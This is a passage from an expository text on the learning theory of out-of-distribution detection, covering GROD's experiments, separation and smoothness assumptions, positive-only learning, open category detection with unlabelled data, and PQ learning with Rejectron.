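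Zhou and colleagues motivate L₂ by the theorem's condition on losses. The connection is loose, because that condition compares two errors on known inputs and does not concern the wrong acceptance of unseen ones. They also point out that L₂ achieves little without outliers, since a network trained only on known classes can keep the probability of "unknown" near zero. GROD therefore creates outliers from the network's features for each batch of training data:

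1. Find the most extreme examples, both along the directions in which the whole batch varies most and along those that best separate the classes.
2. Push each extreme point away from the centre of the batch or of its class by a fixed distance a. With a = 0.1, a point 5 units from the centre moves to 5.1.
3. Draw random points around each new position.
4. Discard points that are too close to a known class, relative to how widely that class spreads in each direction, and thin out the rest at random.
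5. Give the remaining outliers soft labels, which divide the weight between "unknown" and the known classes according to distance, and train on them together with the real examples.

With ten classes and a batch of 64 examples, at most eight outliers remain. At test time, GROD uses a modified version of VIM, an existing method that combines the features and outputs into a score.

Like the reference points in the learning rule, GROD's outliers help train the network to reject inputs outside the training data. But reference points come from μ and must cover every region where unseen inputs may occur, while GROD's outliers lie just outside the known classes. A network could reject inputs there and still accept inputs farther away. GROD also weighs errors on training examples against errors on outliers, which the learning rule does not do.

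The theorems show that suitable transformers exist and that some algorithm can learn with them. They do not cover GROD's outliers, its training by gradient descent or its final score. They also concern risk, whereas the experiments measure AUC and a related error rate.

### How well GROD performs

For images, Zhou and colleagues start from DINO, a transformer pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, and train it for ten more epochs. The known classes come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes. The OOD images range from similar photographs to house numbers and textures. For text, they use the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In one text task, the OOD inputs are requests with unknown intents. In the other, the known inputs are IMDB film reviews and the OOD inputs are Yelp business reviews.

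The image comparison includes five methods that only compute a score from a trained network (MSP, ODIN, VIM, GEN and ASH) and three that change the training (G-ODIN, NPOS and CIDER). The text tests omit ODIN and G-ODIN. FPR@95 is the percentage of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The image results are averages over several OOD collections.

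| Known inputs | AUC, GROD (%) | AUC, best other (%) | FPR@95, GROD (%) | FPR@95, best other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.33 | 98.76 (GEN) | 3.01 | 5.41 (VIM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.79 | 91.60 (GEN) | 18.85 | 24.28 (VIM) |
| ImageNet-200 | 92.08 | 91.18 (VIM) | 30.90 | 33.05 (VIM) |
| Intents, BERT | 95.84 | 93.58 (VIM) | 18.31 | 29.33 (VIM) |
| Intents, GPT-2 | 95.20 | 93.71 (VIM) | 22.87 | 32.87 (GEN) |
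| Intents, Llama | 93.64 | 93.69 (ASH) | 21.60 | 25.24 (VIM) |
| Film reviews, BERT | 96.61 | 78.10 (CIDER) | 13.03 | 57.63 (GEN) |
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | 66.91 | 75.00 (GEN) | 75.12 | 57.80 (GEN) |
| Film reviews, Llama | 67.00 | 57.66 (ASH) | 83.28 | 93.96 (ASH) |

GROD has the best averages on all three image collections, although some margins are small and the tables have no error bars. NPOS does better than GROD when CIFAR-100 is known and CIFAR-10 is unseen, with an AUC of 86.88 per cent against 84.90. With GPT-2, GROD is clearly worse than GEN at separating film reviews from business reviews. That task also fits the reject class poorly, because business reviews can also be positive or negative, so they need not belong to a new class.

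The image tests also differ from the theory in the data used to train the learner. Tiny ImageNet, one of the OOD collections for CIFAR, consists of downsized ImageNet photographs. DINO had therefore already been trained on pictures of these "unseen" classes, though without labels, an advantage that all the methods share.

Removing either the outward push or the extra loss term makes detection much worse. Zhou and colleagues also apply GROD to ResNet-50, a convolutional network that their transformer theorems do not cover. There, GROD's average AUC is 97.72 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.58 for NPOS, and 88.51 on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.86 for NPOS. Since GROD can be competitive where the theorems do not apply, its good results are not evidence for them.

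## Which other assumptions can replace the density-ratio bound?

The density-ratio bound requires a reference measure μ that covers everywhere unseen inputs may occur. Instead of using such a measure, Garov and Chaudhuri assume that the ID and OOD inputs have disjoint supports (the separate space), then add assumptions about distance, smoothness or shape that make learning possible. Their hypothesis class contains every accept-or-reject rule, so disjoint supports alone guarantee that it includes an error-free classifier.

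Garov and Chaudhuri also show how to restore the labels of the known classes. They train a detector and an ordinary classifier separately, and output the classifier's label whenever the detector accepts. If the supports are disjoint, the total error is at most the sum of the two parts' errors. If the supports overlap, this method can fail even when both parts are optimal. Suppose two equally common known classes and the unseen class all have the same distribution, and α is 0.4. The best detector accepts everything, because most inputs are ID, and the classifier then mislabels half of the ID inputs. The risk is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which is higher than the 0.6 from rejecting everything.

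### Uniform and non-uniform learning

Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results depend on the distinction between *uniform* learnability, where one sample size N(ε, δ) works for every domain, and *non-uniform* learnability, where the algorithm uses only the examples seen so far to determine when to stop. In each domain, a non-uniform learner must stop with probability 1, and its α-risk must then be within ε of the lowest possible with probability at least 1 − δ.

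The algorithm can do this for the ID risk by testing its current classifier on fresh training examples. If the true ID risk is above 0.1, the probability that the classifier rejects at most 5 per cent of 300 fresh examples is below 0.024. After a failed test, the algorithm draws more training data and tests again on more fresh examples, so that the probabilities of wrongly passing add up to at most δ.

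No such test exists for the OOD risk, because the algorithm never sees an OOD input. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore look for rules that control the OOD risk with certainty. Suppose a rule's OOD risk is certain to be at most ε once the sample exceeds a size that is the same for all domains, and its ID risk tends to 0 in each domain. Then OOD detection is non-uniformly learnable.

### Accept only what cannot be OOD

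Their general rule is the *maximal zero OOD risk procedure*. It considers every domain in the uncertainty set whose ID support contains the whole training sample S, and accepts an input only if it lies outside the OOD support of all these domains:

B(S) = the intersection, over all domains with S ⊆ supp(D_in), of the complements of supp(D_out).

The uncertainty set contains the true domain, so the rule never accepts an OOD input. How many ID inputs it accepts depends on which other domains are in the set. If the set contains every domain with disjoint supports, the rule accepts only the training examples, because any other point could make up the entire unseen class. Each further assumption removes some domains from the set, which enlarges the accepted region.

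### Supports more than τ apart

Suppose the designer knows that every OOD input is farther than τ from every ID input. Then an input within τ of a training example cannot be OOD. The learner accepts all such inputs and rejects the rest.

The share of ink in each image again serves as an example. Half of the known digits have between 10 and 14 per cent ink and half have between 30 and 40, while the unseen digits have between 20 and 24. The known and unseen digits are at least 6 points apart, so τ = 5 is a valid choice. With training examples at 11, 13, 31, 36 and 39, the learner accepts everything from 6 to 18 and from 26 to 44, which covers all the known digits and none of the unseen ones. A single interval covering all the known digits would also accept the unseen ones, because they lie between the two known groups.

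The learner has to know a valid τ. If the designer wrongly chose 8, the same five examples would make it accept everything from 3 to 21 and from 23 to 47, which includes half of the unseen range. More training data would make this worse, since the accepted ranges would grow until they met at 22. A τ that is too small is safe but makes the learner reject more ID inputs than necessary. With τ = 1, the five examples leave gaps from 32 to 35 and from 37 to 38, and the ID risk is 0.2 if the ink shares are uniform within each range.

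To fix the number of examples in advance, the designer also needs a bound R on the distance between any two ID inputs. If R is 40 points, all ID inputs lie within 40 points of the first example, and this 80-point range can be divided into 16 cells of width 5. One training example in a cell is enough for the learner to accept the whole cell, so it can err only in cells with no training examples.

Cells that each contain less than ε/16 of the ID inputs contain less than ε in total, so we can ignore them. N examples miss any particular one of the other cells with probability at most e^(−εN/16). The probability that they miss at least one is at most 16 · e^(−εN/16), which is at most δ once

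N ≥ (16/ε) · ln(16/δ).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 2,400 examples are enough for any ID distribution within the range. In general, 2R/τ replaces 16. (The paper prints ε instead of δ inside the logarithm.) In d dimensions, the bound on the number of cells is (2√d · R/τ)^d, which is about 10³⁹ for d = 20 and R = 10τ. Fang and colleagues had already proved uniform learnability for separated supports in a bounded input space. Garov and Chaudhuri require only the ID inputs to be bounded.

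Without a known R, the learner can first estimate the spread of the data. It draws (2/ε) · ln(2/δ) examples, or 212 here, and measures the distance from the first example to the farthest. With high probability, at most a fraction ε/2 of ID inputs lie farther than this from the first example. If the distance is 20 units, the range contains 8 cells and about 2,400 further examples are enough, but if it is 20,000 units, there are 8,000 cells and the learner needs about 4.6 million. The learner always stops, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every domain.

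### Densities that fade out

Disjoint supports can come arbitrarily close to each other when no τ is fixed. Garov and Chaudhuri show that learning is still possible if one of the two distributions has a *Hölder-continuous* density f, which means that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^γ

for known constants C and γ. With γ = 1, C is a limit on the slope. The other distribution can be anything, even a single point.

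Suppose first that the OOD density is the smooth one. It is 0 at every ID input, so it can be at most Cτ within a distance τ of an ID input. The learner divides the range into cells of width τ and accepts each cell that contains a training example. Accepted cells may include some OOD inputs, but if inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the OOD risk is at most Cτ. If C is 25, cells of width 0.002 keep this risk to at most 0.05. There are 500 such cells, and the earlier formula gives about 108,000 examples for an ID risk of at most 0.05 with 99 per cent probability.

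If the ID density is the smooth one, ID inputs become sparse near every OOD input, so the learner accepts only cells with many training examples. With the same C and the same targets, it needs 2,000 cells and about 5.9 million examples, and it accepts cells that contain at least 73 examples. On average, a cell that includes any possible OOD input receives at most 37, while a cell with enough ID inputs to matter receives at least 146. The learner needs more examples in this case because it must tell dense cells from sparse ones, rather than occupied cells from empty ones.

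The impossibility proof for disjoint supports relies on narrow gaps in the ID density, which a smoothness assumption rules out. If the slope of the ID density is at most 25, the density can fall from 1 to 0 only over a distance of at least 0.04. An unseen class in the middle of the known region therefore leaves a dip at least 0.08 wide, which is detectable in a large enough sample.

Garov and Chaudhuri remark that most standard distributions, such as the bell curve, are Hölder-continuous for suitable constants. But the support of a bell curve is the whole line, so if the ID distribution is a bell curve, no unseen class can have a disjoint support. Assuming both Hölder continuity and disjoint supports therefore requires densities that reach 0.

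### Convex known regions

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the ID support is convex, it contains the *convex hull* of the training inputs, which is the smallest convex set around them. Accepting exactly the hull therefore gives an OOD risk of 0. In one dimension, the hull is the narrowest interval from the earlier run on intervals. Its expected ID risk is at most 2/(n + 1) for every distribution, so learning is uniform without any bound on the range.

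In two dimensions, the hull can fail. Suppose the ID support is a disc with nearly all the probability spread along its edge. The hull of a finite sample touches the edge only at the training points, so it misses nearly all the ID probability. No other learner succeeds either, since an unseen class may occupy a thin slice cut from the edge of the disc. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the worst-case risk is at least α(1 − α), the same lower bound as for gaps in an interval, even for non-uniform learners.

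Requiring the ID distribution to have a density as well rules out this example, because the edge of a convex set has no area. If the hull misses an input x, some line through x has all the training examples on one side. With enough data, every half-plane that contains at least a share λ of the ID inputs also contains a training example. The hull can therefore miss x only if some line through x has less than a share λ of the ID distribution on one side. The probability of such inputs tends to 0 as λ shrinks, so the hull works under this assumption.

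The speed of learning depends on how much probability lies near the edge of the ID support, so learning is only non-uniform. Suppose nearly all ID inputs are in tiny discs around 200 corners of a regular 300-corner polygon, and the unseen class occupies the other 100. A learner with 100 training examples has seen at most 100 of the ID corners and cannot distinguish the remaining ID corners from those of the unseen class. Bounding the ID support doesn't help, because the polygon can be as small as we like.

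Convexity is a strong assumption for images. It applies to all known classes together, so a pixel-by-pixel blend of a 0 and a 4 would have to be a possible ID input. The convex hull of 784 or fewer images with 784 pixels each also has zero volume, so if the ID distribution has a density, a new ID image falls in the hull with probability 0.

| Assumption in addition to disjoint supports | Accepted region | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
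|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | impossible | impossible |
| more than τ apart | balls around training examples | possible | possible if the ID support is bounded |
| Hölder-continuous OOD density | small cells that contain training examples | possible | possible if the ID support is bounded |
| Hölder-continuous ID density | cells with many training examples | possible | possible if the ID support is bounded |
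| convex ID support, one dimension | convex hull | possible | possible |
| convex ID support, two or more dimensions | – | impossible | impossible |
| the same, with an ID density | convex hull | possible | impossible, even if the ID support is bounded |

### No free lunch

Garov and Chaudhuri prove a general theorem that explains why several of these results need bounded supports. An uncertainty set *shatters* a group of points if, for every way of dividing them in two, some domain in the set has one part in its ID support and the other in its OOD support. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest group it shatters. The set is *closed under mass shifting* if, whenever it contains a domain, it also contains every domain with the same ID and OOD supports, however those domains distribute probability within them.

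A No Free Lunch theorem states that uniform learning is impossible if the uncertainty set has infinite VC dimension and is closed under mass shifting. The proof reuses the earlier argument with 3N inputs and gives the same lower bound of min{α, (1 − α)/2} on the worst-case α-risk. Shattering allows any 2N of these inputs to be the ID ones, and mass shifting allows all the probability to be spread evenly over them. A second version replaces the points with small, separate regions to cover smooth densities as well.

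For example, if the supports must be more than τ = 5 apart, the uncertainty set shatters the infinite sequence 10, 20, 30, and so on. If the ID inputs must also span less than 40, it can shatter at most eight numbers, because any two of them must be more than 5 apart and some domain must have all of them in its ID support.

The theorem does not apply to a density-based space because such a space is not closed under mass shifting. Moving all the OOD probability onto one point, or into a thin strip, would break the upper limit on the density. Such a space can still be unlearnable. Let μ be length between 0 and 1, cut this interval into 4N equal cells, and choose 2N of them at random as the known region. If known and OOD inputs are each uniform over their own cells, the density of the equal mixture is 1 everywhere and b has its lowest possible value. Yet a learner with N examples has seen at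 most half of the known cells and cannot tell the rest from the OOD cells, so the same lower bound applies.

The theorem of Fang and colleagues excludes this case by requiring H to have a finite Natarajan dimension, because no such class contains an error-free classifier for every pattern of cells. The bound b limits how much probability can gather in a small region, and the restriction on H limits how finely the known and unseen regions can interleave. In a bounded region, a fixed gap τ prevents fine interleaving directly, so Garov and Chaudhuri can let H contain every classifier.

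### When a simple hypothesis class is enough

For some classes, realizability makes learning possible without μ, distances or smoothness. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study learning from positive examples alone, which they note is the same problem as OOD detection with one known class. If the only assumption is that H contains an error-free classifier, the zero-risk procedure accepts an input exactly when every classifier in H that is consistent with the sample accepts it. The set of accepted inputs is the *closure* of the sample, an idea that goes back to Balas Natarajan (1987). For intervals, the closure is the shortest interval that contains the sample.

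According to a 1989 theorem that Ben-David and colleagues restate, uniform learning is possible exactly when the finite intersections of classifiers in H form a class of finite VC dimension. Intervals meet this condition because two overlapping intervals intersect in another interval. Axis-aligned boxes also meet it. For such intersection-closed classes, *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that a number of examples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε is enough, where d is the VC dimension.

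Half-planes have a VC dimension of only 3, but they fail the condition because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. The counterexample of VC dimension 1 also fails it, because intersections of its classifiers can reject any finite set of numbers between 0 and 1. For these classes, the designer needs a further assumption, such as the density-ratio bound.

The closure may lie outside H, but Fang and colleagues' definition requires the learner to return a member of H. Suppose each classifier in H accepts exactly the inputs in {1}, {2}, or {1, 2, k} for some other number k. If the sample contains many 1s and 2s and nothing else, the closure is {1, 2}, which is not in H. The learner can still succeed by choosing k at random. With 1,000 candidates for k, it accepts any given unseen input with probability at most 0.001.

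Ben-David and colleagues prove that such a randomised learner exists exactly when H has finite VC dimension and this kind of spreading is always possible. The second condition means that for every η there is a single list length such that every sample has a list of that many consistent classifiers, of which at most a share η accept any given input outside the closure.

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) constructs a class of VC dimension 2 for which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the existence of a deterministic learner, meaning one that makes no random choices. The construction requires an uncountable set of inputs, so it does not apply to digital images. On countable sets, three combinatorial conditions determine whether such a learner exists.

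### Comparison with the density-ratio bound

| Assumption | May the supports touch? | Does it need distances? | What must the learner know? | Limit on H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| density ratio within b | yes | no | how to sample from μ | finite Natarajan dimension |
| more than τ apart | no | yes | τ | none |
| Hölder-continuous density | no, but they may be arbitrarily close | yes | C and γ | none |
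| convex ID support with a density | no, but they may be arbitrarily close | no, only straight lines | nothing further | none |
| realizability alone, one known class | yes | no | H | intersections of finite VC dimension |

Every row except the first and last assumes disjoint supports. This assumption is stricter than necessary for Hölder-continuous densities, because the proofs require only that the smooth density be 0 wherever the other kind of input occurs. To choose the sample size in advance, the designer also needs to know b for the first row and R for the second and third.

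Neither the density-ratio bound nor a gap of τ implies the other. In the earlier example with ID inputs between 0.2 and 0.6, b is only 1.25 but there is no gap. If all unseen digits have exactly 22 per cent ink and the known ones have 10 to 14 or 30 to 40 per cent, a gap of τ = 5 still holds, but no finite b works when μ is length. So the gap assumption suits unseen classes that are concentrated and far from the known ones, while the density-ratio bound suits classes that are spread out and close to them.

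A designer who is unsure about μ can also supply a list of candidate references. Lee and colleagues require only one of them, unknown to the learner, to satisfy the upper limit on density. With five candidates, an equal mixture satisfies the limit with 5b in place of b, because it gives the right candidate a weight of one fifth. Their repeated version of the learning rule, which needs no lower limit, then works with this mixture as the reference. Its bound on the number of examples grows with b², so using the mixture multiplies that bound by 25.

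## What is gained by seeing unlabelled test data?

Every guarantee so far has relied on something the designer knew in advance, such as where unseen inputs might occur or how far they lie from the known ones. A post office that has been open for a week can also use thousands of scanned characters that nobody has labelled. Some of them belong to unseen classes, but these aren't marked.

### Subtracting the known classes

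Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, combine unlabelled test data with a clean sample that contains only known classes. Their example is a classifier that identifies freshwater insects so that scientists can detect environmental changes. Field samples contain some species absent from training, and counting these as known species would distort the conclusions. The scientists may have a reasonable estimate of how common these new species are. They want an alarm for, say, 95 per cent of the specimens from new species, and they check each alarm by hand.

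The method works with any anomaly detector that gives higher scores to less familiar inputs. Let F_in(u), F_out(u) and F_mix(u) be the shares of ID inputs, OOD inputs and all test inputs that score at most u. Since a share α of the test inputs is OOD,

F_mix(u) = (1 − α) · F_in(u) + α · F_out(u),

and therefore

F_out(u) = [F_mix(u) − (1 − α) · F_in(u)] / α.

The clean sample is used to estimate F_in, and the unlabelled mixture to estimate F_mix. If α is known, the formula combines these into an estimate of F_out, the distribution of OOD scores, without any labelled OOD inputs. The learner chooses a tolerated miss rate β, finds the highest observed score u at which the estimate of F_out(u) is at most β, and rejects every input that scores above u.

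Suppose the OOD share of the mixture, α, is 0.1, and 90 per cent of the clean sample and 81.5 per cent of the mixture score at most u. Known inputs that score at most u make up 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the mixture, so OOD inputs that score at most u make up 0.005. That is 5 per cent of all OOD inputs, so rejecting inputs that score above u catches 95 per cent of OOD inputs but also rejects 10 per cent of known ones.

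Dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. If the mixture's share were 82.5 per cent instead of 81.5, the estimated miss rate would jump from 5 to 15 per cent. By a standard inequality, the probability that an observed share differs from the true one by more than t at any score is at most 2e^(−2nt²) for a sample of size n. If both shares are within t, the estimate of F_out is within t(2 − α)/α. Setting this error equal to ε gives the sample size in the theorem by Liu and colleagues:

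n > ½ · ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)².

With n examples in each sample, the rule detects at least a fraction 1 − β − ε of OOD inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. For α = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the three factors are about 2.18, 400 and 361, so each sample needs about 315,500 examples. With the same ε and δ, each sample needs about 7,900 examples for α = 0.5 and 35 million for α = 0.01. To guarantee a detection rate of 95 per cent, β + ε must be 0.05, which requires a smaller ε. Setting both β and ε to 0.025 quadruples the sample size.

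This guarantee doesn't require an error-free classifier, and ID and OOD inputs may overlap. It also still holds if α changes later, but only if the OOD inputs keep the same distribution. For example, if letters replace the digits 6 to 9 as the OOD inputs, the threshold may miss all of them.

*PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the paper, emphasises that the theorem places no limit on false alarms. A detector that assigned scores at random would still meet the target by rejecting about 95 per cent of all inputs.

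### An upper limit on α

The rule also works with an upper limit α′ in place of α if OOD inputs tend to score higher than known ones, meaning that F_in(u) ≥ F_mix(u) for every u. The formula for the estimated miss rate can be written as F_in(u) − [F_in(u) − F_mix(u)]/α′, so a larger α′ reduces the amount subtracted and raises the estimate. In the example, α′ = 0.2 would raise the estimate at u from 5 to 47.5 per cent. The learner therefore chooses a lower threshold, which catches more OOD inputs but causes more false alarms.

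The two samples alone can provide a lower limit on α, but not this upper limit. A test mixture with 10 per cent letters is also consistent with α = 0.2, if half of the OOD inputs are letters and the other half look exactly like known digits. An upper limit requires outside knowledge or an assumption such as realizability, which excludes such lookalikes. Liu and colleagues compare nine estimators of α and report that several give reasonable estimates on synthetic and benchmark data.

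In the 2018 paper's synthetic tests, each input consists of nine measurements. For known inputs, all nine follow a standard bell curve, but for each OOD input, three or four of them, chosen at random, follow a bell curve centred on 3. The detector is an Isolation Forest, which scores an input by how easily random cuts separate it from the other data. With β = 0.05 and n between 100 and 10,000 examples in each sample, the detection rate often fell short of 95 per cent when n and α were small, and generally reached it when both were larger. At n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a detection rate of only about 67 per cent.

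The rate of false alarms depends on the data. In the 2022 paper, an Isolation Forest separated known from unseen classes well on Shuttle, a standard benchmark, but less well on handwritten digits.

### The test data as a reference measure

The unlabelled sample can also serve as the reference points in the learning rule for density-based spaces, which discards every classifier with a training error and then picks the one that rejects the most reference points. This amounts to choosing the test distribution itself as μ:

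μ = (1 − α) · D_in + α · D_out.

OOD inputs make up a share α of μ, so their density relative to μ is at most 1/α everywhere, whatever the unseen classes look like. If H contains an error-free classifier, the ID density relative to μ is 1/(1 − α) throughout the region that this classifier accepts. The earlier argument needs only these two limits, and it bounds the OOD risk by

γ/α + ((1 − α)/α) · ε,

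where ε is the bound on the ID risk and γ is the sampling error of the reference points. At α = 0.1 this is 10γ + 9ε, for any number of pixels.

An unseen class that consists of one repeated image violates the density-ratio bound under most fixed choices of μ. It is harmless here because that image has size α under μ and appears often among the reference points. The bound b is also moderate. At α = 0.1, the equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs has density 5 on the unseen classes and about 0.56 on the known ones, so b is 5.

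This rule doesn't use α, but a designer who wants to fix the sample sizes in advance needs a lower bound on α, whereas the threshold rule needs an upper bound. Also, μ now differs between post offices. A classifier chosen with one office's data has no guarantee at an office with different unseen classes, so each office has to collect its own sample and run the rule again.

### PQ learning

At a real post office, the known digits may change too, for example because people in another region write their 1s differently. *PQ learning* allows for this. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the learner n labelled examples from a training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from a test distribution Q, which can be anything. A single unknown function f in H assigns the correct label, 0 or 1, to every input under both distributions. The learner returns a classifier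 h and a set S of inputs on which to use it, and abstains outside S. Two quantities measure its performance:

- err_Q is the probability that an input from Q lies in S and h labels it wrongly.
- rej_P is the probability that an input from P lies outside S.

An algorithm PQ-learns H if, for all P, Q and f in H, the sum of the two is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough examples.

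It may seem odd to limit abstentions on P when the classifier will be used on Q. But if Q contains only inputs unlike anything in training, abstaining on all of them may be the only safe choice, so no useful limit on Q can hold in general. The limit on P rules out the trivial learner that always abstains. It also carries over to Q as far as the two distributions agree:

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q),

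where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any region. If a fifth of the characters at an office are OOD and the known digits look as they did in training, the distance is at most 0.2. With a rej_P of 0.015, the learner then abstains on at most 21.5 per cent of all characters.

Intervals on a line show how unlabelled inputs help. Suppose f outputs 1 inside an unknown interval and 0 outside it, and every training example has the label 0. The interval could lie in any gap between two training examples, and a learner that sees only the training data can't abstain in all the gaps without rejecting nearly everything. A learner that also sees the test inputs can abstain only in gaps that contain more than k of them and output 0 elsewhere. Since the true interval lies within a single gap, this causes at most k errors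 on the test sample. The earlier impossibility proof no longer applies, because it placed the unseen class in a gap too narrow to notice, and the learner can now notice when many test inputs fall in that gap.

### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension d:

1. Choose a classifier h in H with the fewest training errors, and start by accepting every input.
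2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on all training examples, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most accepted test inputs.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain from now on wherever c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

The bound on errors follows from the stopping rule. Neither h nor the true function f makes an error on the training examples, so they agree there, and f is always a candidate in step 2. When the algorithm stops, f and h therefore disagree on at most a share ε of the test inputs that remain accepted, and these disagreements are exactly the errors of h.

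Rejectron never abstains on a training example. The set S is also fairly simple, since at most 1/ε + 1 classifiers determine it. By the usual VC argument, a simple set that contains all n training examples also contains most fresh inputs from P. This gives a rej_P of roughly d/(nε), ignoring logarithms. A smaller ε reduces errors but allows more rounds and more abstentions, and the two balance when ε is about √(d/n). The exact theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

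err_Q ≤ 2ε\* and rej_P ≤ ε\*, where ε\* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals (d = 2) and δ = 0.05, a sample of 10,000 examples limits errors to 26 per cent and abstentions to 13 per cent. With a million examples, the limits fall to 3.1 and 1.5 per cent.

When P and Q are equal, ordinary learning achieves a rate of about d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that √(d/n) is the best possible rate for PQ learning in general, even with unlimited unlabelled data. To see why, suppose 500 unusual images each have probability 1/10,000 under P, and Q is uniform over these images. The correct label is 1 for 25 of them and 0 for every other input. If H contains all classifiers that output 1 on at most 25 inputs, d is 25. A training sample of 10,000 misses about 184 of the unusual images, including about 9 with label 1. Abstaining on all 184 rejects 1.8 per cent of P, and labelling them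 all 0 gives an error of 1.8 per cent on Q. More inputs from Q don't help, because they are unlabelled.

The guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows the training data, the classifier h and the algorithm. After seeing a fresh test sample from P, the adversary may replace any of its inputs with others. With high probability, Rejectron still makes few errors on the altered sample and abstains on few of the original inputs.

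### What PQ learning promises about unseen classes

In PQ learning, every input has a correct label among the ordinary ones, and abstaining is a reject option rather than an additional label. If the task is to say whether a digit is even or odd, a classifier trained on 0 to 5 may accept a 7, label it "odd" and be right. Montasser (2023) describes this kind of test in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, with training on the digits 0 to 5 and testing on 0 to 9. A low err_Q there would not mean that the classifier had recognised any digit as new. An abstention isn't evidence of a new class either, because the learner may abstain on a known digit in unfamiliar handwriting.

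The theorem yields a guarantee for unseen classes if the labels are "known" and "unseen". Every training example then has the label "known", a case that Goldwasser and colleagues mention as a useful form of anomaly detection. Suppose H contains a rule f that separates known from unseen inputs without error, and the system rejects an input if h labels it "unseen" or if the learner abstains. Each unseen input that the system accepts is then one that h has mislabelled. OOD inputs make up a share α of Q, so the OOD risk is at most err_Q/α. For intervals with a million examples and α = 0.2, this bound is about 15 per cent.

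This bound is pessimistic if the known digits haven't changed. The example with 500 unusual images was difficult because inputs with known labels were rare in training and common in testing. When Q only adds unseen classes to P, no known input becomes more common. By the theorem of Lee and colleagues, the earlier learning rule then achieves a rate of about 1/n for one known class, using the test data as its reference points. PQ learning has the slower square-root rate, but its guarantee also covers changes in the known classes.

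### Tests on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. The training set had 7,000 images of each of eight lower-case letters. Half of each test set consisted of new images of the same letters. In the "natural" test set, the other half were capital versions of these letters. In the "adversarial" one, the other half came from eight images that the classifier got wrong, one for each letter, each repeated 3,000 times with a single pixel slightly changed.

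The simplified version makes only one pass. It trains a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, and abstains when an input looks sufficiently like test data. On both test sets, with a suitable threshold, it abstained on few inputs from the training distribution and made few errors on the test inputs it accepted.

SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from the training data alone when to abstain, served as a comparison. It did very well on the capitals, with an error rate of 0.81 per cent, and rejected little beyond the share of ordinary letters that its settings led it to reject. On the adversarial set its reported error rate was 76.78 per cent, presumably for the near-copies only, because ordinary letters make up half of the set. A method that doesn't use the test sample cannot detect that the same mistake occurs 3,000 times in it.

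The capitals in this experiment belong to known classes, since "A" and "a" have the same correct label. The test therefore shows that the method can flag unfamiliar forms of known classes. It doesn't measure how often a system with a reject class would correctly output "unknown".

### The computational cost

For step 2, Rejectron builds an artificial data set that contains each training example n + 1 times, with the label h gives it, and each accepted test input once, with the opposite label. It then looks for the classifier in H with the fewest errors on this set. H may contain no classifier that fits all these labels, so the search amounts to *agnostic* learning, or learning with arbitrary label noise, which is computationally hard even for some simple classes.

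Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that a weaker tool is enough, namely a *reliable* learner, which almost completely avoids one kind of error. In the positive version, it must produce almost no false positives and miss only slightly more positives than the best classifier in H with no false positives. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first trains an ordinary classifier c and splits the inputs by its output. For the slice where c outputs 0, it combines training inputs, which keep their true labels, with test inputs, which it labels 1. A reliable learner then finds a region that contains many test inputs and almost no training inputs with true label 0. The algorithm abstains in this region and repeats the search until it finds no substantial region. It treats the other slice in the same way, with the labels reversed.

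The slicing is necessary. Suppose each classifier in H divides the plane along a straight line through the origin. The training inputs are a point u and its mirror image −u, and the test inputs also include v and −v, whose labels are unknown. The learner must therefore abstain on v and −v, but no line through the origin can separate them from u and −u, because u and −u never fall on the same side. Each slice contains only one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate those two points. The simplified method in the letter experiment has no slices, so it would fail on this example.

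Kalai and Kanade also give a reduction in the other direction, building a positive reliable learner from a PQ learner. They use the negative examples as training data and the positive ones as unlabelled test inputs, then output 1 wherever the PQ learner outputs 1 or abstains. PQ learning and reliable learning are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

This equivalence suggests that PQ learning is hard even for conjunctions, which are easy to learn in the ordinary PAC sense. A conjunction is a rule such as "output 1 if features 2, 5 and 9 are all present". An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would give an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas, which output 1 if at least one of several conjunctions holds. The question of whether such a PAC learner exists goes back to Valiant's 1984 paper, and researchers widely believe that none does.

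PQ learning is efficient for some other classes, such as parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of certain features are present. The learner can abstain on every input whose label doesn't follow from the training data by linear algebra. Nobody knows an efficient method for learning parities with noisy labels, and several cryptographic systems depend on that problem being hard. PQ learning thus appears to be harder than PAC learning and easier than agnostic learning. The difference in difficulty is only in computing time, because a number of examples polynomial in the VC dimension is enough in all three models.

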